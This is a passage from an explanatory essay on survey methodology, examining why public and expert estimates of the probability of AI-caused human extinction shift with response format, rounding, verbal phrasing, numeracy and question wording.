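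Both groups overestimated, but in different ways. The researchers fitted a curve to each student's answers, of the form

estimate = 10<sup>*a*</sup> × (true proportion)<sup>*b*</sup>,

where *a* shifts all the estimates up or down and *b* sets how steeply they rise with the truth. Averaging the published values for men and women gives *a* ≈ 1.32 and *b* ≈ 1.17 for decimals, and *a* ≈ −0.41 and *b* ≈ 0.63 for "1 in X". From those we can work out a typical answer in each format.

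| True proportion of white dots | Typical answer in decimals | Typical answer in "1 in X" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 2,400 | About 1 in 800 |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 160 | About 1 in 190 |
| 1 in 100 | About 1 in 11 | About 1 in 46 |

The "1 in X" format gave estimates about four times lower for the most common dots and about three times higher for the rarest. It also turned a hundredfold difference in how common the dots actually were into a roughly 18-fold difference in the estimates.

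These errors are large for a task that shows the evidence on the screen, but tiny compared with a factor of 600,000. The dots limit what anyone could plausibly answer, whereas a question about extinction has no such limits, so a respondent with only a vague sense that it's unlikely can accept 2% as easily as 1 in 30 million. The large drop probably reflects how loosely people hold these numbers as much as it reflects the format, although the examples could also account for a lot of it.

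People might not notice that their two answers conflict. In the last of five experiments by Cohen and colleagues, students converted between decimals and "1 in X" in both directions, to test whether both formats lead to a single mental sense of amount. Cohen and colleagues conclude from all five experiments that each format seems to have its own. If that's right, people have to convert by rule, as with a memorised multiplication table, so a wildly wrong result may not feel wrong.

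### Why "1 in X" can feel larger

Research on how people react to numbers they are *given* seems at first to contradict the survey. Savadori and Pighin, in *Understanding the 1-in-X format effect in risk communication*, told people about an invented disease and asked them to rate the chance of catching it, from extremely low to extremely high. People who read "1 in 50" rated the chance higher than those who read "20 in 1000", though the two are equal. The researchers ran ten preregistered experiments to find out why. Greater empathy with the one person affected didn't explain the difference. They think the main reason is that people found it easier to picture "1 in 50" and to think of real-life examples of it, although people weren't any quicker to come up with an example.

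Risks also tend to feel smaller as percentages than as frequencies. Schneider, Kerr and colleagues (2023), in *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis*, review evidence that "5%" seems less risky than "1 in 20 people". They also cite an older finding that "1 in 20" seems less risky than "10 in 200", the opposite of what Savadori and Pighin found for their pair. The review is fairly clear about percentages, but the direction of these effects isn't settled for every kind of frequency.

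The "1 in X" format makes a risk feel larger, yet people who answer in that format give smaller numbers. The same effect may explain both results. Suppose Ruth feels that AI extinction is a remote possibility, and 0.1% matches that feeling. If 1 in 1,000 sounds alarming to her, she will have to go down to 1 in 100,000 or lower to find a number that matches. The reader who blamed the format made the same comparison between 0.1% and 1 in 1,000.

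This account is plausible but incomplete. Cohen and colleagues tested the same kind of reversal by giving a new group of students a number and asking them to produce the dots. Their average curves imply that, at 1 in 100, students who read "1 in 100" made about 1.7% of the dots white, while those who read "0.01" made about 1.1% white, consistent with the idea that "1 in X" feels larger. But if people were only translating between amounts and numbers, overestimating when they name a proportion should mean underestimating when they produce one. The students overestimated in both tasks, so something about the act of responding also affected their answers. The presentation studies also find moderate shifts on rating scales, which can't easily explain a change of nearly six orders of magnitude.

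The Forecasting Research Institute has responded to these problems by looking for better questions. Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, says that people mostly treat very small chances as zero, but give them too much weight once someone asks about them. The institute wanted to learn whether good forecasters can tell 0.001% from 0.000001%. It considered asking them whether a risk is higher or lower than a known one, such as the risk of being struck by lightning. A reader suggested that people first choose a range, such as between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, and then narrow it down.

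By September 2024 the institute had begun a large experiment along these lines, using questions whose answers researchers can look up. Karger gave the example of how likely an American is to die from a bee or wasp sting. Early results from a few hundred people suggested that some formats produce more accurate answers than others, though Karger wasn't sure this would hold up. Even if it does, we'd have to assume that a format that works for bee stings also works for extinction. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that even skilled forecasters face limits with unprecedented events.

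### Words in April, percentages in June

Asking for numbers instead of words can make the public look much more worried. On 2 and 3 June 2023, Rethink Priorities asked 2,407 US adults for the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Adjusted to match the adult population, the mean answer was 26% and the median 15%. The most common answer was about 1%, and an estimated 13% of adults would answer exactly zero. Seven weeks earlier, Elsey and Moss had offered phrases instead of percentages, and about 66% chose "not at all likely".

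These results are hard to reconcile if we take them at face value. Only about half of adults put the chance of human extinction at 15% or less, but 66% would choose "not at all likely". If those 66% are the people who gave the lowest percentages, about 16% of adults would have to put the chance above 15% and also call it "not at all likely".

But the polls covered different periods. The April poll asked about the next 10 and the next 50 years, and the June poll asked about the 77 years to 2100. If the risk were the same every year, 15% by 2100 would mean about 2% over 10 years and 10% over 50. "Not at all likely" is an ordinary way to describe a 2% chance, but it fits a 10% chance less well. Rethink Priorities doesn't say which period the 66% refers to when it recalls the earlier result. The figure seems more likely to come from the 10-year question, because 22% of adults thought extinction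 at least moderately likely within 50 years. If another 66% had called it "not at all likely" over that period, no more than 12% would be left to call it "slightly likely".

The longer horizon might explain much of the contrast between the two polls, which also used separate samples. They are therefore weaker evidence of a format effect than the institute's survey, in which the same people answered questions about the same date. Rethink Priorities warned that the answers could be very sensitive to the wording of the question and the response options.

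Surveys that ask for a percentage can also get different answers from each other. The institute's graduates and the adults in the June poll were both recruited through Prolific, and both gave a percentage for AI extinction by 2100, but the graduates' median was 2% and the June median was 15%. The graduates were more educated than the general population, and they also answered questions about other dangers, which may have encouraged them to divide the risk among them. Respondents in June also read a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, which may have raised their estimates if they read it before giving a percentage. Percentage questions also differ in how respondents enter their answers, and AI Impacts has compared text boxes, sliders and buttons.

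Of the same June respondents, 59% agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed. Rethink Priorities reports these answers separately from the respondents' probability estimates. A correlation between the two would usefully add to the published associations because it would use a numerical estimate specifically for AI, though agreeing that something is a priority isn't the same as backing a particular law.

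A verbal scale loses information when most people choose the same phrase. If a fraction *f* of people share one answer and the question ranks everyone else perfectly, the correlation between the recorded ranks and the true ranks is √(1 − *f*³). For *f* = 0.66 that is about 0.84, so a verbal scale can weaken the measured link to policy views even if everyone uses the phrases in the same way. For the 13% who answered zero in June, the correlation is 0.999, so their shared answer has almost no effect.

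### Lower numbers in the same order

The 600,000-fold change may well make extinction estimates worthless for judging the size of the risk. But whether the format changes who gives a higher estimate than whom matters most for studying their link with policy preferences.

Five invented respondents rate their support for a pause from 0 to 10. They give their probability of AI extinction first as a percentage, then in the "1 in X" format. The last two columns show two possible sets of "1 in X" answers.

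| Respondent | Support for a pause | Percentage | "1 in X", same order | "1 in X", new order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amir | 2 | 0.1% | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 30 million |
| Beth | 4 | 1% | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 50 |
| Carlos | 3 | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 1 in 1 billion |
| Dana | 7 | 10% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Erik | 6 | 50% | 1 in 50 | 1 in 100 million |
| *Median* | *4* | *2%* | *1 in 30 million* | *1 in 30 million* |
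| *Rank correlation with support* | | *0.8* | *0.8* | *0.3* |

Both sets of second answers have the same median, and both show the drop the institute found. In one set, everyone's estimate fell but the order stayed the same, so the rank correlation with support for a pause is still 0.8. In the other, Erik moved from the highest estimate to the second lowest and Beth from the second lowest to the highest, and most of the correlation is gone.

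The ordinary correlation for these five people falls from 0.58 with the percentages to 0.44 with the "1 in X" answers, even though both formats put the people in the same order. It falls because Erik's "1 in X" estimate is so much larger than everyone else's. A rank correlation avoids this problem, but it doesn't help if a pollster gives different formats to different people and pools the answers, because a person's rank would then depend largely on which format they got.

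Some format effects could change how respondents rank by perceived risk. Schneider and colleagues warn that people comparing 1 in 500 with 1 in 700 may take the larger denominator to mean the larger risk. If some respondents make that mistake when they fill in the X in "1 in X", the most worried among them will give the smallest probabilities. Anchors could also change the ranking if some people copy the lowest example and others ignore the list. Two people who agree about the risk might then give very different answers, depending on how far the example is from the uninfluenced answer.

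The risk-ladder experiments provide a little evidence about rank order. The researchers correlated people's numeric estimates with their ratings of the same risks on other kinds of scale, which tests whether the questions measure the same belief. Ladders and comparison risks didn't improve those correlations. So giving people context can make their numbers look more realistic without making them a better guide to what people think.

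For extinction, the most useful test would be to correlate the graduates' percentages with their own "1 in X" answers. Neither Karger's account of the survey nor the institute's announcement gives that correlation, but the institute could calculate it from the answers it already has. A high rank correlation would mean that both formats put the graduates in mostly the same order, so the typed percentages could still be a decent measure of who is more worried. If the correlation were near zero, at least one of the two formats would be a very poor measure of who thinks extinction more likely.

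## What do people mean when they answer 5% or 50%?

Giving a number to express a phrase is the *verbal use of a number*. The graduates who wrote 2% and later 1 in 30 million may have meant something like "possible, but really unlikely" both times. The best evidence that people use numbers this way concerns those who answer 50%.

### Fifty-fifty

By the late 1990s, several surveys had asked for the chances of fairly unlikely events, such as dying from breast cancer or smoking, and suspiciously many people had answered 50. Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin (1999), in *Fifty-fifty=50%?*, ran two studies to find out why. The excess of 50s appeared when people had to come up with their own number and vanished when they had a scale with explicit response options. People who sincerely believed the chance was 50% should have given that answer either way. Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin concluded that some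 respondents write 50 to mean "fifty-fifty", an everyday way of saying they have no idea.

In a follow-up with a large sample of adolescents and adults, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2000), in *Verbal and numerical expressions of probability*, found that people answered 50 less often when asked what percentage of a population would suffer some harm than when asked about the risk to one individual. Children, less educated adults and people who were worse with numbers answered 50 more often. People also did so more for events that felt outside their control.

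Both results are a problem for questions about extinction. There is only one humanity, so a pollster can't ask about its extinction as a percentage of cases. Most respondents presumably also feel they have no control over whether AI kills everyone.

We can also ask people what they meant. In *Measuring risk perceptions*, Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2012) had 1,020 people judge their chances of living or dying in the next 10 years, then say whether they gave each number as a good estimate or because they didn't know the chances. People who answered 50% were more likely than others to say they didn't know. Answers that people explained as "don't know" were also less correlated with age, illnesses and visits to specialists, which should all be related to the risk of dying.

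We'd expect that pattern if "no idea" answers were hiding a link between extinction beliefs and policy preferences. But we already know that older and sicker people are more likely to die, so a weak correlation with age or illness suggests a bad measurement. We don't have independent evidence of how closely beliefs about AI extinction should track support for a pause.

### Other numbers can be empty too

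Gouret (2015), in *What can we learn from the fifties?*, found a way to detect empty answers without asking people to admit to them. The data came from an American survey between 1999 and 2001 about a $1,000 investment in a mutual fund. Respondents first gave the lowest and highest amounts it might be worth in a year, then the chance that it would be worth more than some threshold. Someone who said $600 and $1,100 would be asked for the chance that it would exceed $500. They should answer close to 100%, since $500 is below their own lowest figure. If they say 50%, they can't be using the same beliefs for both questions.

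By this test, at least 65% of the 50s contained no information. But the 50s made up at most 70% of the answers that Gouret identified as uninformative. The others were mainly multiples of 5 and 10, such as 20 or 85, which look like reasonable estimates. So a pollster who throws out every 50 may still keep many uninformative answers, and some of them could be 5s and 10s.

In *Precise or Imprecise Probabilities?*, Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari (2019) asked older Americans for their chance of developing dementia, and then whether the number was exact or rounded. Those who had rounded could give a more exact number or a range. People who first answered 0, 50 or 100 were no vaguer than the rest, so we can't assume that someone who answers 50 is clueless and someone who answers 20 isn't. The 50s weren't necessarily solid estimates, though, since nearly half of all respondents had only a range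 in mind.

### What to do with the surplus 50s

In *What Number is "Fifty-Fifty"?*, Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues (2002) proposed redistributing the excess 50s in surveys that have already used an open-ended question. Researchers estimate how many people would have chosen 50 on an explicit scale, keep that many 50s, and spread the rest over the other answers.

Suppose 200 people in a survey of 1,000 write 50%, and the other 800 give an average of 10%. The overall average is 18%. If an explicit scale would have produced only 80 answers of 50%, we have 120 too many. Spreading those 120 people over the other answers, in proportion to how common each answer is, brings the average down to

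(80 × 50 + 920 × 10) / 1,000 = 13.2%.

This assumes that people with no idea would have answered like everyone else if pushed to give a real estimate. That may be wrong if, for example, they are less interested in AI than other respondents and would mostly have written 0.

Redistribution also doesn't identify which 120 people to move. This doesn't matter for an average, but to correlate extinction estimates with policy preferences we need to know what each person believes. We could drop all 200 people who wrote 50%, but we'd lose the 80 who meant it, who may be among the most worried people in the sample.

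A follow-up question would be better. Gouret describes a large American survey in 2008 in which people who gave a 50% chance that shares would rise were asked whether they thought a rise and a fall were equally likely or were just unsure. Researchers then left out those who were unsure. A pollster could do the same for AI extinction at almost no cost, though Gouret's results suggest asking everyone the follow-up, not only those who answer 50%.

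A few people who answer 50% to mean "no idea" can greatly distort the results. In the 2018 survey of American online workers, about 24 people typed 50 or more. If 12 of them typed exactly 50 for this reason, those 12 would account for about a fifth of the variance in the estimates, and in an ordinary correlation they would count as 12 of the most worried people in the survey.

Showing people the answer options probably reduces the number who say 50%. *Measuring Subjective Probabilities* (Bruine de Bruin and Carman, 2018) found fewer 50s in a Dutch national sample with a visual scale than with an open-ended question. Kestin and Soares's ranges should have discouraged such answers too, but the label "roughly a coin flip" on the middle range may have encouraged them.

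### Does 5% mean "it could happen"?

Similarly, many people who write 1% or 5% for AI extinction may only mean that it's possible but very unlikely. People rarely go below 1%, so 1% and 5% are the obvious small answers for anyone who doesn't want to rule extinction out.

Both the graduates' far lower "1 in X" answers and the clustering of percentages on a few round numbers fit this account.

In the dementia survey, Giustinelli and colleagues asked people who had rounded a precise probability to give the exact number. Those with very small probabilities tended to have given a higher number at first. If this also happens with extinction, a typed 5% may often be higher than what the person believes at the time. But the people in the dementia survey had said that their first answer was rounded, and many who write 5% for AI extinction might insist that it was exact.

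The analogy with 50 is weaker than it looks. The common expression "fifty-fifty" contains the number, so it's easy to see why someone thinking it would write 50. No equally common phrase contains the number 5. Someone who thinks "it could happen" has to turn that into a percentage, and we need evidence about how people do this.

The interview study *Responses to provision of personalised cancer risk information* offers a little evidence on how people understand such numbers. Interviewers told members of the public their own chance of developing breast or colon cancer in the next 10 years, and almost everyone thought it was low. Some were clearly reacting to the size of the number or its place on the scale without much idea of what it meant. One man over 60 said, "Just seems a low number. I don't know whether it is or not".

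The interviewers also asked what number *would* count as a high risk. Answers ranged from 0.5% to 60%. The most common was 10%, chosen by seven people, while three chose 5% and three chose 1%. Over half were unclear about why they had picked their number. If people think about AI in the same way, one respondent may write 5% to mean "probably not" and another to mean "alarmingly high". Ruth, who wrote 5% and strongly backs a pause, could easily have meant the second.

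We don't have direct evidence about extinction itself. The clustering could be ordinary rounding, and the drop in the "1 in X" survey could be due to the examples. To test the hypothesis, a pollster could ask the same people to describe the risk in their own words, type a percentage, and then explain in an interview how they got from one to the other. If most of those who type 5% say something like "you can't rule it out", and can't say why they didn't type 1% or 0.01%, the hypothesis is probably right. If they mostly say "about a one in twenty chance" and defend it against other numbers, it's wrong. Elsey and Moss's poll in words and Rethink Priorities' poll in percentages can't be used for this test, because they used separate samples.

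### How much is just rounding?

Economists have learned a lot about rounding from the Health and Retirement Study, which asks Americans over 50 dozens of percent-chance questions. In *Tail and Center Rounding of Probabilistic Expectations*, Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari (2018) analysed seven rounds of the survey between 2002 and 2014, with an average of 107 answers per person. Most people used multiples of 5 and 10. When people were asked about the chance of an economic depression in the United States within 10 years, 23% of the responses were 50, and only about 1% weren't multiples of 5.

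About half of the respondents rounded less near the ends of the scale than in the middle, while only about 5% did the opposite. For example, someone might answer 40 or 60 to one question and 2 or 95 to another. This counts against a strong version of the hypothesis, in which every small number means the same thing, because at least some people seem to distinguish 2% from 10%.

But in any one round, only 10–14% of respondents gave a number from 1 to 4 or from 96 to 99 as their most precise answer, and even they were working in whole percentages. Someone who thinks the chance of extinction is one in a million and answers in whole percentages has to choose between 0, which means extinction can't happen, and 1, which is 10,000 times too high.

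Whether this matters depends on how we calculate the correlation. Rounding to the nearest 5 points creates errors with a standard deviation of about 1.4 points (5 divided by √12). The estimates in the 2018 survey had a standard deviation of 16, so rounding would add less than 1% to their variance. Even someone who writes 5% when they mean one in a million is off by only 5 points. Most of these errors would barely affect an ordinary correlation, but it's very sensitive to people who write 50 when they have no idea.

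For a rank correlation it's the other way round. Someone who writes 50% without meaning it can't distort the result much more than anyone else whose rank is wrong. But the median in the 2018 survey was 1%, so someone who writes 5% when they mean one in a million jumps from near the bottom of the ranking to well above the middle. If many people do this, switching to ranks fixes the problem with the 50% answers but worsens the problem with the 5% answers.

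### From words to numbers

If extinction estimates often begin as phrases, their accuracy depends on whether people attach similar numbers to similar phrases. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) found that they don't, in an experiment with 924 people, mostly Australians. Participants read statements from US intelligence reports, such as a warning that the situation in Afghanistan would "very likely" get worse, and gave the number they thought the writers had in mind. The US intelligence agencies' official table defines "very unlikely" as 5–20% and "likely" as 55–80%.

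Without the table, participants' ranges overlapped with the official ones by only 32% on average. Printing the official range in brackets after the phrase raised this to 66%. Letting people click through to the table hardly helped, since about half never opened it.

People disagreed most about the phrases for low probabilities. The standard deviation of their best estimates was about 21 percentage points for both "unlikely" and "very unlikely", compared with 13 for "likely" and "very likely". The average for "unlikely" also varied with context. It was 29% in the intelligence statements, 22% when the phrase stood alone, and 44% in earlier work on climate reports that Wintle and colleagues cite.

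A spread of 21 points is large enough to put people in the wrong order. Suppose one person thinks AI extinction is "unlikely" and another thinks it's "very unlikely", and that the average numbers for these phrases are 10 points apart. If the numbers people attach to each phrase follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 21, the person who thinks extinction is less likely will give the higher number about 37% of the time, which is not far from the 50% expected by chance. This happens much less often when the phrases are far apart. The same calculation for "unlikely" and "likely", with the averages from the intelligence statements, gives the wrong order only about 4% of the time.

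The experiment also provides some of the best support for the hypothesis about 5%. In a separate task, 809 people said what probability each of seven phrases meant to them, without any context. For "almost no chance", the lowest of the seven, they gave higher numbers than the official table. So a person who thinks there is almost no chance of AI extinction, and converts the phrase in the same way, could easily write 5% or more without believing that the risk is that high.

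Some evidence also suggests that people answer 50% more often when they are given probabilities only in words. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, gave 1,202 people probabilities as words, numbers or both. Those who saw numbers, with or without words, were less likely to answer 50% and better at telling low probabilities from high ones.

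Experts also think in words. *Medicine in words and numbers* describes experts who assessed large numbers of probabilities on a scale with both verbal and numerical labels. The more uncertain they felt, the more they thought in words. Few questions would make people more uncertain than whether AI will cause human extinction, so we should expect a lot of verbal thinking behind the answers.

Asking people the same question again won't reveal that they turn words into numbers differently. Someone who always writes 5% to mean "it could happen" will write 5% again next month, even if other people use a quite different number for the same phrase.

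### Is there a precise belief behind the number?

So far we've mostly assumed that people have fairly definite beliefs but express them badly. For tiny probabilities, they may not be able to form a definite belief, since nobody has much experience that would help them tell a 1 in 10,000 chance from a 1 in a million chance.

People can detect some small differences. The students in Cohen and colleagues' dot experiments got the amounts wrong, but in both formats they could tell very rare dots from merely rare ones. That doesn't show that people are as good at distinguishing probabilities they have to imagine.

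Dementia is a halfway case, because most people know what it is and many have seen it in their family. But in the survey by Giustinelli and colleagues, the ranges people gave for its probability had a median width of 20 percentage points, and a tenth of the ranges were at least 80 points wide. A sizeable share of these people gave a range that didn't include their first answer. If someone says 10% and then says "between 20 and 40", it isn't clear that the 10% measured a belief.

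We expect ranges for AI extinction to be at least as vague. A person whose honest answer is "somewhere between 0 and 30%" has no single true value, such as 12%, that a better questionnaire could extract. The best we can do is record the range. This would still be useful, because someone with a range of 0–30% might want different things from governments than someone with a range of 0–1%. If both had to give one number, both could write 5%, even though that is outside the second person's range.

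### Five people who write 5%

The five invented respondents below all answer 5% when asked for the chance that AI will cause human extinction. The last column gives their support for a pause on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Respondent | What they have in mind | Belief, as far as they have one | Support for a pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farah | Has read about AI risk and settled on one in twenty | 5% | 6 |
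| George | Thinks it's a bit above 5% and rounds | 7% | 7 |
| Hana | "You can't rule it out, but come on" | 1 in a million | 2 |
| Ivan | Anywhere from 0 to 40%, and doesn't want to sound hysterical | Around 20% | 9 |
| Joan | Has never thought about it, and 5 seems a safe answer | None | 5 |

Farah, George, Hana and Ivan are in the same order on belief as on support for a pause, so the rank correlation between the two is 1. But all four gave the same extinction estimate in the survey, so a reader could reasonably conclude that the estimate is unrelated to their very different policy preferences.

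The problem gets worse when we compare them with people who gave other answers. Karim believes the probability is 1%, answers 1%, and rates his support for a pause at 4. His estimate is 10,000 times higher than Hana's real belief, but her survey answer is higher than his. Because she supports a pause less than he does, the pair counts as evidence against a link between belief and support, even though their real beliefs fit that link.

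A follow-up question could show what most of these people meant. Hana would say she meant only that extinction was very unlikely, George would say 7%, and Ivan would give his range. Joan would say she didn't know. Her rating of 5 out of 10 for a pause must come from something other than a belief about extinction, and no change to the response format will make her 5% measure such a belief.

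## Are numerate people and experts more consistent?

If people give strange extinction estimates mainly because percentages confuse them, people who are good with numbers should give fewer strange estimates. *Numeracy* is the ability to understand and use numbers, including percentages and small probabilities. Psychologists measure it with short quizzes. One common question is how many of 1,000 people with one lottery ticket each will win a €10 prize if each ticket has a 1% chance of winning (the answer is 10).

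Many people get such questions wrong. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, a guide for people who write decision aids for patients, gives these results from a national survey in the United States:

| Task | Correct answer | Share who couldn't do it |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the largest risk: 1 in 10, 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 | 25% |
| Turn 20 in 100 into a percentage | 20% | 30% |
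| Find 1% of 1,000 | 10 | 40% |
| Turn 1 in 1,000 into a percentage | 0.1% | About 75% |

The last task matters most here because someone who thinks AI has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing human extinction has to type 0.1 into a percentage box. About three-quarters of Americans apparently can't make that conversion and could easily type 1 or 0.001 instead.

Some highly educated or numerate people still make basic mistakes with numbers. *Numeracy and the Perception and Communication of Risk* (Peters, 2008) cites a study in which 16% of highly educated people failed easy questions about the size of risks, such as whether 1%, 5% or 10% is the largest. In *Health numeracy in Japan*, respondents from a very numerate population got nearly 90% of the answers right on average, but nearly 30% of them got each of two conversions involving decimals wrong.

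The quizzes also measure numeracy fairly imprecisely. *"R" you getting this?*, a study of how well the public understands infection rates, used a three-question quiz that included the lottery question, and counted people as highly numerate only if they got all three right. Cronbach's alpha was 0.62, which implies an average correlation of only about 0.35 between questions. One slip puts a capable person in the less numerate group, so comparisons between the groups probably understate how much numeracy matters.

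### "10%" and "10 out of 100"

Peters and colleagues told people about a psychiatric patient, Mr Jones, and asked how much of a risk he posed. Half of the participants read that of every 100 similar patients, "10%" would commit an act of violence. The rest read the same sentence without the percent sign. Highly numerate people saw about the same risk either way, while less numerate people saw significantly less risk when they read the percentage.

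According to slides from Decision Research, the institute where Peters worked, the less numerate people who read the percentage gave an average rating of 2.5. The other three groups averaged between 3.7 and 3.9. The statistics on the slides imply only about 46 participants, so the true gap could be much smaller or larger. But the Association for Psychological Science's *Numeracy* describes the same pattern in other research, where only less numerate people saw more risk in a 1 in 100 chance than in a 1% chance.

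In another of Peters's experiments, people could win a prize by drawing a coloured jellybean from one of two bowls. The first bowl held 9 coloured beans and 91 white ones, and the second held 1 coloured bean and 9 white ones. The second bowl gave a better chance of winning (10% against 9%), but 33% of less numerate people chose the first, compared with 5% of highly numerate people. Those who chose the first bowl seem to have paid more attention to its nine winning beans than to its 91 losing ones. People who pay so little attention to the total may struggle with the "1 in X" format, where only the total changes.

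Numbers can mislead numerate people too. In one study, people rated a bet with a 7 in 36 chance of winning $9 at 9.4 out of 20 on average. Another group rated the same bet at 14.9 when losers also had to pay five cents, though that makes the bet strictly worse. Peters and colleagues later found that only highly numerate people made this mistake. They seem to have compared the $9 with the five cents, which made the $9 look better. Highly numerate people might therefore make more use of a list of comparison risks, such as lightning strikes, than less numerate people. We can't assume they would resist the anchors in the "1 in X" survey.

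Peters also argues that less numerate people base decisions less on numbers and more on emotions, moods, and their trust in scientists, government and experts. Similarly, in an experiment with intelligence forecasts, less numerate readers tended to judge by the accompanying story, and more numerate readers by the stated probability.

Low numeracy could weaken or strengthen the link between extinction estimates and policy preferences. A less numerate respondent who distrusts technology companies might support a pause for that reason and give a more or less arbitrary probability of extinction. But if the same distrust leads the respondent to give a high probability, the two answers will agree, even though neither came from a belief about how likely extinction is.

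Numeracy may also affect how high or low people's answers are. *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19* found that more numerate people saw the risk of dying from the disease as lower, especially when the risk was small. A comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's plans, *Identify and validate better methods of eliciting low-probability forecasts*, suggests excluding forecasters who handle small probabilities badly, or giving their answers less weight. That would probably remove some bad measurements, but if more numerate people also give lower estimates of AI risk, it would change which opinions the survey represents.

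### A line instead of an empty box

Better response formats may help the people who struggle most with probabilities. In their Dutch experiment, Bruine de Bruin and Carman asked a nationally representative sample for the chances of dying, catching flu and other health events. They randomly assigned each person to type a percentage, click on a line from 0% to 100%, or click on a similar line with a magnifier that appeared after the click. Both lines produced fewer answers of 0, 50 and 100 than typing did, especially among people with low numeracy.

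Because the researchers assigned the formats at random, the formats caused the difference. At least some of the round numbers in ordinary surveys therefore come from the empty box and not from beliefs. But fewer 50s are an improvement only if the new answers are closer to what people believe. Someone who has no idea can click near 43 as easily as type 50, and a researcher would find the 43 harder to recognize as uninformative. The test is predictive validity, or how well the answers predict things they should be related to, such as a person's later health, but nobody can run that test on extinction.

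A plain line also works poorly for extinction probabilities, because all those below 1% fall in its first hundredth. On most screens, 1 in 200 and 1 in a million are less than a fingertip's width apart. A magnifier would help only if it enlarged that part of the line enormously.

### Does expertise protect?

Experts' judgments can also depend on how a probability is presented. Peters describes a study by Paul Slovic and colleagues of experienced forensic psychologists and psychiatrists, who judge the risk of violence for a living. When they read that 20 out of every 100 patients like Mr Jones would commit an act of violence, 41% refused to discharge him. When they read that such patients had a 20% chance of doing so, only 21% refused.

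AI researchers work with probabilities more than most people, but their forecasts also depend on how the question is asked. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Half of the participants gave the probability that this would happen within 10, 20 and 50 years. The rest gave the number of years until the probability would reach 10%, 50% and 90%.

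A researcher with settled expectations should be able to answer either version from the same beliefs. Someone who thinks there is an even chance within 25 years would, if given fixed years, put the chance below 50% for 20 years and above 50% for 50 years. If given a fixed probability of 50%, they would answer 25 years. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, however, the wait for an even chance was 34 years with fixed years and 17 with fixed probabilities. Researchers were randomly assigned to a version, so the gap can't be explained by one version attracting more optimists.

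An even larger gap appeared when the survey asked about occupations instead of tasks. The combined forecasts gave machines an even chance of being able to do every task by 2047 and every occupation by 2116. An occupation is more or less a collection of tasks, so the dates should be close. The researchers who ran the survey don't know why they are so far apart, but they point out that only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The people asked about occupations had also just considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers one at a time, which may have reminded them how hard some jobs are to automate.

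*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey of AI researchers and the public, used the same split between fixed dates and fixed probabilities. It also explained beforehand that 50% means an event is as likely to happen as not. That might discourage some people from writing 50% to mean "no idea", but it doesn't help them choose another number.

### Three wordings of the extinction question

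The AI researchers' extinction estimates varied much less. Each participant saw one of the survey's three wordings at random, all of which covered severe disempowerment as well as extinction. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* gives these results for 2023:

| Cause in the question | Deadline | People | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | None | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
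| Human inability to control advanced AI | None | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances | 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The median for loss of control differs from the others. People gave higher probabilities to extinction caused by humans losing control of an advanced AI than to extinction caused by AI advances in general. That is inconsistent, because the general event includes the specific one and can't be less likely. The means differ by 3.2 points, about 2.7 times the standard error, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. In 2022, the medians were also 5% for the general wording and 10% for loss of control. Naming a way for extinction to happen probably made it easier to imagine.

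The doubling of the median makes the change look bigger than it was. Many people answer in multiples of 5, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when a modest share of people change their answers. About 51% of those asked about loss of control gave at least 10%, compared with 41% for the wording with the lowest share of the three.

The 100-year limit hardly changed the median answers, even though a risk over all time must be at least as large as the risk over one century. The researchers may expect nearly all of the danger to come within 100 years, or they may not have given the deadline much thought. We can't tell which from the medians alone.

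Nearly all of the same people also divided 100% among five long-run outcomes. Their mean for extremely bad outcomes was only 9%, well below the means in the table, though the median was again 5%. This suggests that people gave fewer very high answers when their probabilities had to add up to 100%. The question's premise that machines will eventually outperform humans should have raised the estimates if it had any effect. Some participants may have considered disempowerment bad but not extremely bad, which would explain part of the difference.

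Katja Grace, who leads the survey, doubts that people who answer 5% actually believe in much smaller probabilities. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace argues that someone who believes 0.0001% and feels obliged to enter a whole number would naturally choose 0 or 1, not 5. Many researchers also gave 10% or more. If the 5s were confused attempts to express tiny probabilities, either the higher answers would have to be confused too, or the distribution of true beliefs would have a strange gap around 5%.

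The first argument seems strong for people who are comfortable with numbers, but it's weaker for anyone who starts from a phrase like "it could happen" and never thinks of a number like 0.0001%. Grace accepts that many of the 0s and 1s may stand for tiny fractions of a percent, but says this wouldn't affect the median.

Grace also notes that researchers who have thought a lot about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines give estimates similar to or somewhat higher than those of other researchers. If comparison with rare events made people realise that their numbers were far too high, we'd expect those who had thought longest to have lowered theirs already. But people who find AI frightening may also choose to spend more time thinking about it. Some people could therefore lower their estimates after reflection while the average among those who have thought most stays high.

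The median among people who had thought about the subject a little or very little was also 5%. AI Impacts gave respondents "I can't remember thinking about this" as an example of "very little". As Grace argues, this result shows that worried enthusiasts didn't produce the headline figure. But we would also see it if 5% were a comfortable answer for people with no view. Like Joan, some of these researchers may have had no estimate until they took the survey.

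### The objections from researchers

Several AI researchers have objected to the survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said that many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and that some required participants to assume machines would one day outperform humans at every task. He also doubted that most participants were analyzing the risks carefully.

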